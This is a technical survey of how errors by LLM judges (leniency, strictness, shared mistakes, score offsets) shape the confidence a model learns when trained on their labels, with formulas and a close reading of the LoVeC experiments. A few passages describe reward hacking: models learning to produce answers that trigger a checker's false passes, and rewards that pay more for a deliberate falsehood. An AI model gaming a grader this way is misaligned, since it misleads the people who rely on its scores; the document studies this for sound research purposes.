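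| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Judge slope (J) |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | 0.919 | 0.84 |
| The relevant knowledge | 0.852 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.29 |

Giving the judge a reference answer worked better than giving it a source text, presumably because it only had to compare two answers and didn't have to work out the right one from the text. But the source text gave most of the same improvement, which is useful for questions that have documents but no answer key. The judge may not need the whole document, since in another test the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors.

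Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judge models without a reference gave too much credit to wrong answers in all three languages tested. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally agreed with the human grades. They recommend checking a judge on a sample with references before using it without them, which would also suit a trainer who has an answer key for only some questions.

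The benefit of a reference answer depends on there being one right answer. On news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found that a reference misled the judge. When the judge could see the article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors, but also showing it a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. With the reference summary and no article, the judge did no better than when it saw only the summary it was grading (balanced accuracy of 0.552 versus 0.565).

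This probably happens because the judge treats any difference from the reference as a mistake. Suppose the question asks for an attraction at the 1964 World's Fair, the reference is "the Unisphere", and the model answers "the Carousel of Progress". Both were there, but a judge that only compares the two answers will mark the model's answer wrong. For questions like this, a trainer should give the judge a source to check against, or a list of acceptable answers with an instruction that the list is incomplete.

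A judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges either the correct reference or a version with a wrong name or other entity swapped in, along with answers that matched one or the other. When the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training, its scores became unreliable. Relying on its training may sometimes lead a judge to pass a right answer despite a mistake in the reference. But it can also lead the judge to fail a right answer, even with the correct reference in its prompt, because what it learned is wrong or out of date. Such errors will be most common on obscure or recently changed facts, where accurate labels matter most for the answering model.

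### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the sharp rise in false passes mentioned earlier, as the answering model gets stronger, in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions, using about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no reference answers, and they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

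A stronger model also solves more of the easy problems, so its mistakes come from a different mix of questions. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong solutions each judge caught on only those problems that every model had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Even if Qwen2.5-72B had passed every right solution by Qwen3-32B, its judge slope would have been only 0.17. The pattern held across all three subjects and nearly all the judges.

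Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. Strong models make fewer of these, as Zhou and colleagues confirmed by having a separate model look for them. When a strong model makes a mistake, such as missing a case early on, the rest of the solution usually follows consistently from it, so a judge looking for visible slips won't find any.

Using a stronger judge helped little when the solutions came from strong models. GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering out the wrong ones, and neither was much use. *Hard2Verify* found the same pattern with newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in those by the other two. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything as correct.

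A model's wrong answers are usually ones it rated as probable, and a judge trained on much the same text is likely to rate them as probable too, so it may pass them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) represents this with a mathematical model in which each wrong answer has its own chance of passing. Some of the answering model's common mistakes have a chance close to one, so checking them again doesn't help. Suppose a judge passes 20% of wrong answers on average. If every wrong answer had the same 20% chance each time, requiring three passes in a row would let through only 0.8%. If the judge always passes the same fifth and always catches the rest, three checks let through 20%, the same as a single check.

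The number of false passes can fall even as the rate rises, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model gets 40 of 100 answers right and the strong one gets 90 right. At the rates above, the judge passes about 19 of the weak model's 60 wrong answers and about 8 of the strong model's 10. Only about two of the strong model's mistakes are then labeled 0, so training has very few examples from which it can learn to recognize its own mistakes.

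### Judges make the same mistakes

If judges erred independently, a majority vote would catch most of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is simpler than grading answers, but 100 people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label served as the right answer.

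Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors went together. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%.

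All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, so a trainer who kept only the unanimous labels would still have about one wrong label in eleven. People also disagreed about some of these items, so part of the shared error may reflect real ambiguity. But Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of it.

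Changing the kind of judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary judge models with Jev, a system that gives only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. They expected its different design to lead to different mistakes. All the judges assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a grading criterion, which people had also rated. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For a second system of the same kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

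A majority vote can pass a fluent wrong answer and make that verdict seem more authoritative than a single judge's. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, reports that ordinary majority voting helps only marginally.

### Judges that are too strict

Some judges fail too many right answers, often because the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared reference-based yes-or-no grades with human grades on 624 answers. The judge wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. So a match with the reference is usually trustworthy, but a mismatch may need checking against other facts. The study tested this on 26 answers that a dataset had labeled wrong but the study's annotators found to be true. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29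 and 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. The strict judge of statute questions in *Beyond Case Law* also compared answers with a reference.

Judges without a reference can also be too strict. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems the judge's own solution is often wrong, so it rejects a right answer for being different. In their sample of wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. Gupta and Joshi, citing this study, report that judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The same judge can therefore pass a coherent wrong solution to a hard problem and reject an unfamiliar right one.

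Judges that use rating scales aren't always generous. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Jev and all the ordinary judge models gave lower average ratings than people on six of the seven sets that used ordered levels. These judges had written descriptions of each level, unlike a judge that is only asked to rate a response from 1 to 10. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

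Question difficulty and prompt design can change the direction of a judge's errors. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with teaching assistants on 670 student answers from a bioinformatics course. Most of the models were slightly too strict on questions of medium difficulty and clearly too generous on hard ones. This may be partly because the assistants gave the hard answers an average score of only 0.40, which left more missing points for a model to credit wrongly. The smallest model, Llama-8B, gave too much credit to about 45% of the hard answers and too little to about 5%.

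Poličar and colleagues also found that models graded more strictly when given only a list of criteria and more leniently when given only examples of graded answers. Models given both fell in between, and their grades were closest to the assistants'. Overall accuracy was about the same in all three versions, so it would not have shown the difference.

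## How judge errors become overconfidence or underconfidence

A model trained on a judge's labels with a proper scoring rule scores best when its stated confidence equals the judge's pass rate for each kind of answer. The judge's false pass rate (a) and false fail rate (b) determine how far that pass rate is above or below the true chance of being right.

### From error rates to stated confidence

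Take a group of answers that the model can't tell apart, and let p be the share that are right. The judge passes a share 1 − b of the right answers and a share a of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is:

r(p) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

This is a standard result about training on faulty labels. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives it in the same steps, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves it for classifiers trained with a different family of objectives. The pass rate rises linearly from a, when every answer is wrong, to 1 − b, when every answer is right. The slope is the judge slope, J.

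Suppose a lenient judge passes 20% of wrong answers (a = 0.20) and fails 5% of right ones (b = 0.05), close to the rates reported earlier for a weak judge of science rubrics. Of 100 answers, 50 of them right, it passes on average 47.5 right ones and 10 wrong ones. The model therefore learns to state 57.5% confidence when it is right 50% of the time. The table compares this judge with a strict checker that never passes a wrong answer but fails 30% of the right ones.

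| True chance of being right | Confidence learned from the lenient judge | Confidence learned from the strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 63% |
| 100% | 95% | 70% |

The error in the learned confidence is:

r(p) − p = a − (a + b)p

The judge's errors cancel at p = a / (a + b), which is 80% for the lenient judge. If 80 of 100 answers are right, this judge passes 4 of the 20 wrong ones and fails 4 of the 80 right ones. Below 80%, it wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails, so the model becomes overconfident. Above 80%, the reverse happens and the model becomes underconfident.

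With the strict checker, a is zero, so the model is underconfident about every answer that has any chance of being right. It never learns to state more than 70% confidence, so a user who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence would never act.

A judge that passes every right answer and some wrong ones makes the model overconfident at every level of accuracy below 100%. Judges of strong models can come close to this. Zhou and colleagues found that one judge caught only 17% of a strong solver's wrong solutions and passed the other 83%. If it also passed every right solution, the solver would learn to state at least 83% confidence in every answer, including 85% for answers that are right 10% of the time.

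The ratio of a to b determines the crossing point, and their sizes determine how far off the confidence is. A much better judge with a = 0.02 and b = 0.005 has the same 80% crossing point, but it raises a true 10% only to 11.75%. The next table applies the formula to error rates given earlier.

| Grader | Crossing point | True 10% becomes | True 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, MATH-500 | 67% | 39% | 79% |
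| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 9% | 81% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 5% | 8% | 55% |
| Weak LLM judge, medical rubrics | 60% | 19% | 85% |
| LLM judge, questions about statutes | 17% | 11% | 77% |

These predictions assume that each grader would make mistakes at the same rates on the trained model's answers. Calling a judge simply "lenient" or "strict" can be misleading. In the table, for example, the MATH-500 judge passes a third of wrong answers, yet it would make a model underconfident about its best answers.

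A model's average confidence can hide both errors. Suppose a model gets 60% of one half of its answers right and all of the other half. After training on the lenient judge's labels, it states 65% confidence on the first half and 95% on the second. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, but it is overconfident by five points on the first half and underconfident by five points on the second.

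Lee and colleagues derive the same line for a model's overall score. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a judge overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones.

A judge with equal error rates in both directions pulls confidences towards 50%, so those above 50% become too low and those below become too high. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that when errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, the learned probabilities are less certain on average and no longer calibrated to the correct labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) replaced 10% to 40% of a classifier's training labels at random. The classifier's average confidence went from 6.6 points above its accuracy to between 4.6 and 24.3 points below. Part of that drop may have come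 from temperature scaling, which also used the wrong labels.

### Smaller gaps in the same order

If one kind of answer is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the lenient judge passes 87.5% of the first kind and 80% of the second. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5 because uniform errors multiply every gap by J. They don't change the order, so a model that learned r(p) exactly would rank its answers as well as one trained on perfect labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) explains that this scaling makes AUROC robust to errors that depend only on the true label.

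The ranking can still suffer when labels are limited, because smaller gaps are harder to detect. A trainer needs about 100 correctly labeled answers of each kind for the gap between 90% and 80% to be twice its standard error. That number rises to about 190 with the lenient judge and about 570 with the MATH-500 judge (J = 0.50).

If J is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its labels give no information about which are right. If J is negative, the model learns the reverse ranking.

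*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same thresholds for reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. When J is positive, wrong answers disappear, and judge errors mainly affect how long this takes. Confidence training tolerates judge errors less well. As Gupta and Joshi explain, common reinforcement learning methods compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, and subtracting that average removes a and leaves only J. Confidence training can't subtract the average because the model has to learn the level of the labels as well as the differences between them, so more training can't remove an a of 0.20 from the stated confidence.

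### What the formula assumes

The loss has to be a proper scoring rule. With absolute error, training on the lenient judge's labels would push the model's confidence to 100% on answers that are right 45% of the time, because the judge marks more than half of them correct.

The model's stated confidence also depends on whether it can tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones. Suppose half of its answers have a 10% chance of being right and half have a 90% chance, but it can't tell which are which. It will state 57.5% for all of them, which is the lenient judge's pass rate across the whole set. If it could separate them, it would state 27.5% and 87.5%. A narrow range of confidences can therefore come from a poor judge or from a model that doesn't know which of its answers are good, and the range alone isn't enough to determine which.

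The model's stated confidence approaches r(p) only if training comes close to the lowest possible loss. If a model starts out stating 95% for everything, short training or a strong penalty on drift from its original behavior may leave its confidence somewhere between 95% and r(p). The judge doesn't cause this remaining overconfidence. A strict judge might even seem to reduce it, because its low labels push stated confidence down more strongly.

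Finally, the error rates have to stay the same during training. This is a reasonable assumption in supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed, but not in reinforcement learning, where the model can learn to write answers that trigger the judge's mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that passed wrong answers close to the right number. The checker's false pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. If a judge's false pass rate rose that high during confidence training, almost every answer would pass, and the model would learn to state nearly 100% confidence whatever its accuracy. Measuring the false pass rate before training would not have revealed this problem.

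### When errors depend on the answer

Menon and colleagues also give the formula for errors that vary from answer to answer. For an answer x:

r(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) × p(x)

Suppose a model writes fluent answers and plain ones, and half of each kind are right. The judge marks 5% of the right answers in each group as wrong. It marks 40% of the fluent wrong answers as right, but only 5% of the plain wrong ones.

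| Per 100 answers | Fluent | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass (of 50) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong answers that pass (of 50) | 20 | 2.5 |
| Pass rate | 67.5% | 50% |

The model learns to state 67.5% confidence for a fluent answer and 50% for a plain one, even though both are equally likely to be correct in this example.

If the two groups are the same size, the judge's average false pass rate is 22.5%, and the uniform formula predicts 58.75% for every answer. Both the prediction and the actual result are off by 8.75 points on average. In the actual result, though, all of the error falls on the fluent answers, which doubles the average squared error. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that the probabilities a model learns depend on where the wrong labels fall as well as how many there are.

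Judge errors can also put answers in the wrong order of confidence. If fluent answers are right 40% of the time and plain ones 60%, the judge passes 62% of the fluent answers and 59% of the plain ones, so the model will be more confident in the fluent answers even though they are right less often. Plain answers would have to be right 63% of the time to get the same confidence as fluent answers that are right 40% of the time.

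More data doesn't remove the error. The standard error of the observed pass rate falls from about 4.7 points with 100 fluent answers to about 0.5 points with 10,000, but the estimate converges on 67.5%, which is 17.5 points too high. A better model can even make things worse. A model that couldn't recognize fluency would state 58.75% for both groups, while one that recognizes it easily learns the judge's full bias toward fluent answers.

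In reinforcement learning, the judge's preference can also change which answer the model gives. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that reports its confidence honestly expects a reward of p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. When a judge grades the answers, this becomes r², where r is the probability that the judge passes the answer. Suppose the model can choose between a plain answer that is right half the time and a fluent one that is right 30% of the time. Their pass rates are 50% and 56.5%, so the expected rewards are 0.25 and 0.32. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward from the fluent answer, even though it is less likely to be right.

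The most harmful case is a popular misconception that the model and the judge share. Suppose the model always gives the same wrong answer to one kind of question and the judge always accepts it, so p is 0 and r is 1. If such answers make up a fifth of the model's wrong answers and the judge catches the rest, the judge's false pass rate is 20%, the same as the lenient judge's. The uniform formula predicts a confidence of 20% for an answer that is surely wrong, but a model that can recognize these questions will learn to state 100% on them.

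#### Errors that follow difficulty

Errors can also vary with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that judges without a reference wrongly failed 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The share of wrong answers that judges caught showed no clear trend with difficulty, so suppose the judge passes 20% of wrong answers throughout (a = 20%). If a model is right 40% of the time on the hardest problems and 90% on the easiest, the judge's pass rates are 32% and 91%. A model whose confidence matches those rates is underconfident on hard problems and slightly overconfident on easy ones, the reverse of what uniform errors usually produce. In this example, the judge's pass rates still rank the two groups correctly, but the gap between them is 59 points instead of the true 50.

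Menon and colleagues give conditions under which errors like these don't change a ranking. The error rates must depend only on a score that puts answers in the same order as p. They must be highest for answers that are right about half the time and must not rise towards either extreme. The false fail rate minus the false pass rate must also not rise as p rises. These conditions fit a judge that errs mainly on borderline cases. They don't fit a judge misled by fluency, because two answers with the same p can have different error rates.

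They also show that if a(x) and b(x) are equal for each answer and below one half, r(x) is above 50% exactly when p(x) is. Judge errors then don't change a yes-or-no decision at a 50% threshold, but they can change how answers rank. Suppose one answer has a 95% chance of being right and a 30% chance of being misgraded, and another has an 80% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being misgraded. The judge has a 68% chance of passing the first and a 77% chance of passing the second.

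### Graded credit

For long answers with scores between 0 and 1, a simple model of the judge's score g, when the true score is s, is:

g = c + d × s + noise

The offset c raises or lowers every score, and d is the slope. A d below 1 compresses the scale, so differences between answers look smaller than they are. The noise varies from one grading to the next and averages zero. A yes-or-no judge is the special case in which s is 0 or 1, c is the false pass rate a, and d is J.

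Under a Brier loss, the model learns to report the judge's average score, which is c plus d times the average true score. With c = 0.30 and d = 0.60, the model learns a confidence of 0.42 for answers that deserve 0.20, and 0.87 for answers that deserve 0.95. The learned confidence equals the true score at c / (1 − d), or 0.75, so the model is overconfident below that score and underconfident above it.

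The noise doesn't change this average. If the judge gives an answer 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 equally often, the loss is lowest at 0.75, the same as if it gave 0.75 every time. The noise adds the same amount to the loss whatever confidence the model states, so its main effect is that the trainer needs more answers. But anything that shifts the average also shifts the confidence the model learns.

This assumes that the noise averages zero, which is hard to satisfy at the ends of the scale. A perfect answer can't score above 1, so if the judge gives it 1 two times out of three and 0.7 the third time, its average is 0.9. The reverse happens at the bottom, so noise that looks harmless pushes average scores at both ends toward the middle.

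Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much offsets vary. Twelve judge models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points. If a trainer divided the scores by 1,000 to make labels, those two judges' labels for the same essays would differ by about 0.22 on average. All twelve judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed the difference. Averaging a judge's repeated scores made it more consistent but no more accurate, as the formula predicts, because averaging removes the noise and leaves c and d.

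Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. If a trainer changed versions halfway through labeling, answers of the same quality could get labels 0.13 apart. If the two batches looked alike to the model, it would learn an offset midway between the two versions' offsets. If the second batch covered different subjects, the model could learn to be more or less confident about those subjects only because the judge had changed.

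Smaller judges can also have large offsets. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23.0 points above the human average, and the average gap was 27.7 points when direction is ignored. Most of its error was therefore in one direction, which a model trained on its grades would learn.

Compression is harder to notice because it can leave the average score unchanged. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favors the middle of a six-point scale for reviewing papers. Of 1,000 papers, 550 deserved one of the two middle scores, and the judge gave those scores to about 633. It gave too few of the lowest and highest scores. Yet by the published counts, the true scores and the judge's scores both averaged 3.55. A trainer who compared only the averages would miss the problem, and the model would learn to be too cautious about the best papers and too generous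 to the worst.

If a trainer estimates d as the slope of the judge's scores plotted against one person's scores, noise in the person's scores will make the estimate too low. For example, if true scores have a variance of 0.04 and the person's noise adds 0.01, a judge with no compression will have an estimated slope of 0.8 instead of 1.

The formula also assumes that the judge's score rises in a straight line with the score an answer deserves, but a real judge's scores may flatten near the top. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 to answers that deserve 0.4, 0.85 to those that deserve 0.7, and 0.95 to perfect ones. One kind of answer always deserves 0.7, and another deserves 0.4 half the time and 1 the other half. Both deserve 0.7 on average, but the model would learn a confidence of 0.85 for the first and about 0.73 for the second. With a straight line, both would get the same confidence.

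### How errors on claims compound

When a judge grades claims separately, small errors on each claim can become large errors about the whole answer. The earlier answer with eight independent claims at 90% each is entirely correct 43% of the time. The lenient judge passes each claim 87.5% of the time, so if its mistakes are also independent, it passes all eight 0.875⁸, or 34%, of the time. If the label is 1 only when every claim passes, the model learns to state 34%, which is 9 points too low, even though the judge's pass rate on each claim is only 2.5 points too low.

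The judge that was lenient on single claims is strict on whole answers. It fails 5% of true claims, so it passes an answer with eight true claims only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the time and wrongly fails the other 34%. It passes 20% of false claims but only about 10% of answers with at least one false claim, because an answer passes only if the judge passes every claim in it. A trainer who measured a and b on single claims and applied them to whole answers would get the direction of the bias wrong.

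The effect grows with the length of the answer. A fully correct answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. A model trained on these labels would learn to lower its confidence in longer answers even when it had no doubt about any of the claims.

Whether the model becomes overconfident or underconfident still depends on how accurate the claims are. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, the judge passes it 72.5% of the time. All eight claims are then true 5.8% of the time, but all eight pass 7.6% of the time, so the model becomes overconfident. The switch between overconfidence and underconfidence stays at 80% accuracy per claim, because raising both probabilities to the eighth power doesn't change which is larger.

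If the label is the share of claims that pass, the judge's errors don't compound. In the first example, the average label is 0.875 and the average share of true claims is 0.90. This error stays at 2.5 points however long the answer is, even if the judge's mistakes are correlated.

When the label requires every claim to pass, the model's stated confidence depends heavily on whether the judge's mistakes are independent. Suppose they are correlated within an answer, so that the judge fails all the true claims in 5% of answers and, separately, passes all the false ones in 20%. It then passes 95% of flawless answers and 19% of flawed ones, or 52% of all answers. The model would state 52% when the true chance is 43%, so it would be overconfident. If the mistakes were independent, it would state 34% and be underconfident, even though a and b, measured claim by claim, are the same in both cases.

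## What happened when models were trained on judge labels

Researchers have rarely tested the predicted distortion, r(p), on language models' stated confidence. The most detailed evidence for long answers comes from *LoVeC*, which trained two models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence and, in one experiment, changed the judge.

### A confidence after every sentence

Each training question asked for a paragraph about a subject from WildHallu, a set of 7,919 people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about. The judge, GPT-4o, was given each answer with the top ten Google results for its subject. It wrote a short analysis of each sentence and scored the sentence from 0 (entirely false) to 10 (every fact accurate). Each sentence's label was its score divided by ten.

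Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B first went through one epoch (one pass over the training data) of supervised fine-tuning, on their own answers with the judge's scores written in as confidences. They then had a second epoch of one of three kinds:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continued in the same way.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model to prefer one text over another. Both texts in a pair had the same sentences, but the preferred one had the judge's scores and the other had random wrong scores.
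- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several new answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

GRPO needs a grade for every new answer, and grading with GPT-4o would have cost too much. The judge was therefore a frozen copy of the base model, which also received the search results.

In the main test, each model scored the sentences of the same text, which the base model had written, and GPT-4o graded those sentences. The table gives the WildHallu results on a scale of 100. ECE-M is the calibration error for graded scores described earlier, and the correlation is between the models' and GPT-4o's rankings of the sentences. LUQ, the strongest earlier method, estimates confidence by comparing an answer with other sampled answers.

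| Method | Llama: Brier | ECE-M | Correlation | Gemma: Brier | ECE-M | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 22.5 | 26.3 | 28.9 |
| LUQ | 14.5 | 21.5 | 56.8 | 11.9 | 16.3 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 5.0 | 60.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 51.8 |
| GRPO | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 52.2 |

DPO and GRPO beat SFT on every measure for both models. The untrained Llama had an ECE-M of 6.0, nearly as good as DPO's 5.0, but its confidence had almost no relation to which sentences were accurate. Training Llama mainly improved how well its confidence ranked accurate sentences above inaccurate ones.

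SFT and DPO used the same GPT-4o labels, so the labels can't explain the gap between them. Part of the severe overconfidence that *LoVeC* reports after SFT may come from how the model picks its score. SFT trains a model to assign each score the probability that the judge gives it, but LoVeC's models always wrote the most probable token. Suppose the judge gives one kind of sentence a 10 six times out of ten and a 2 otherwise. The average is 6.8, but the most probable score is 10, so the model states full confidence.

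In theory, DPO has the same problem. For a single sentence with random wrong scores as the alternatives, its ideal solution gives each score c a probability of:

π(c) ∝ π₀(c) × q(c)^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the model's probability before preference training, q(c) is how often the judge gives that score, and β controls how far the model may drift. When β is below 1, the exponent favors the most common score even more strongly. The formula r(p) assumes that the model's score is near the average label, and of the three methods, only GRPO's reward trains the model toward that. DPO was still well calibrated, perhaps because the judge gave similar scores to sentences that the model couldn't tell apart.

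#### The human check

Two people scored 312 sentences from 50 of the answers, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.91 between the two people's scores and 0.88 between GPT-4o's scores and their average. GPT-4o therefore ranked the sentences almost as another person would.

But if GPT-4o had added one point to every score below 10, the correlation would barely have changed, and models trained on its labels would have learned to be up to 10 percentage points overconfident. The average gap between GPT-4o's scores and the human ones would have been more useful for confidence labels.

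### Does the reward favor honest confidence?

GRPO's reward starts from the logarithmic score. With c for the stated confidence and y for the judge's score, both divided by ten, the reward for a sentence is computed in three steps:

loss = −[y × ln c + (1 − y) × ln(1 − c)]

R = 10 × (1 − loss / 6.91)

reward = sign(R) × |R|^1.5 + 1.5 × y

The code replaces a confidence of 0 or 1 with a value one millionth away from it to avoid an infinite loss. The power of 1.5 exaggerates the difference between good and bad rewards, and the last term is a small bonus for accurate sentences.

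If the judge always gives a sentence the same score, the power doesn't change the best confidence, because it keeps rewards in the same order. If the score varies, the model maximizes the average of the rewards after the power is applied. That average can be highest at a different confidence than the average of the original rewards, so the reward is no longer proper. The table shows the effect for sentences that get either a 10 or a 0, where it is largest.

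| Chance that the judge gives 10 | Best confidence without the power | Best confidence with the power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 71.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 96.3% |

The power therefore pushes confidence away from 50%, but by less than two percentage points in these cases. LoVeC's models can only write whole numbers from 0 to 10, so in practice the power changes the pass rates at which they should switch from one number to the next. For example, they should switch from 8 to 9 when the judge's pass rate reaches 83.5%, instead of 85.5%. An offset in the judge's scores could easily matter more.

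Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, identify a more serious problem with rewards of this kind. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a model does best by being honest about its confidence and trying to answer correctly if:

1. f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c at every confidence, and this ratio is never positive.
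2. Near zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition makes the reward proper. The ordinary logarithmic score meets it but fails the second, so it can reward being wrong on purpose, as shown earlier. LoVeC's reward fails both. A sentence that is certainly false, stated with a confidence of 0, earns 31.6, while one with a 90% chance of a perfect score, stated with a confidence of 9, earns 30.9 on average. A deliberate falsehood therefore earns a higher reward than any sentence with less than about a 95% chance of being right.

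Tan and colleagues found that models exploit such rewards on some datasets, but LoVeC's models apparently didn't. Their average factuality was 0.72 before GRPO and 0.73 after, and their answers stayed about the same length. The calculation above leaves out smaller rewards for informativeness and format, and training also penalized drifting from the original model. Longer training might produce a different result.

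*LoVeC* also tried rewards based on the squared and absolute gaps between confidence and grade. ECE-M was 2.5 with the logarithmic reward, 8.7 with the squared one and 10.8 with the absolute one. *LoVeC* credits the logarithmic reward's success partly to its being proper, but squared error is also proper, and the power in the logarithmic reward makes it slightly improper. The logarithmic reward probably did better because the model learns faster from steeper penalties. With that reward, ECE-M was still falling when training stopped, from 15.2 at the start to 4.2 after 4,500 steps and 2.5 after 5,667.

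### Swapping the judge

The judge ablation in *LoVeC* comes closest to testing whether better labels produce better confidence. It replaced GPT-4o's labels for SFT and DPO with labels from the base Llama-3-8B, which also had the search results.

| Training | Labels from | Brier | ECE-M | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | GPT-4o | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 |
| SFT | Llama-3-8B | 8.2 | 9.0 | 49.6 |
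| DPO | GPT-4o | 6.0 | 5.0 | 60.4 |
| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 7.2 | 9.8 | 58.0 |

The weaker judge's labels nearly doubled the ECE-M after DPO but cut it by about 40% after SFT. Ranking performance changed much less, falling by 1.5 points after SFT and 2.4 after DPO. This is what one would expect if the two judges differed mainly in the level and spread of their scores, which affect calibration more than ranking. The table gives one figure per setting and no margin of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

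GPT-4o graded the test, which favors the models trained on its labels. Suppose people would give one kind of sentence an average grade of 0.70, while GPT-4o gives it 0.78 and Llama gives it 0.66. A model that learns GPT-4o's average states 0.78 confidence and gets a perfect result on the test, although it is 8 points overconfident by the human grades. A model that learns Llama's average does worse on the test, where it is 12 points off, although it is only 4 points off by the human grades.

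The DPO result could therefore partly reflect differences in how the two judges score, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels are closer to the truth. The SFT result is harder to dismiss because Llama's labels gave better results even though the test favored GPT-4o's. But Llama isn't necessarily the better judge, because if its scores were lower or included more middle values, they could have offset the overconfidence that SFT produces. Comparing the two judges' scores for the same sentences would show whether they differ in these ways.

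GRPO reached an ECE-M of 2.5 on a test graded by GPT-4o, with a copy of Llama-3-8B as the judge during training. *LoVeC* describes this method as free of any stronger judge, but the model had almost certainly already learned from GPT-4o's scores, since it started GRPO with the same Brier score, ECE-M and correlation as the SFT model trained on GPT-4o's labels. A fair test of whether a weak judge is good enough would start GRPO from the SFT model trained on Llama's labels.

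### Training with known grader errors

Other researchers have deliberately added errors to a grader, or swapped in a weaker one, and measured the effect on reinforcement learning. They trained models to answer correctly and measured accuracy but not stated confidence.

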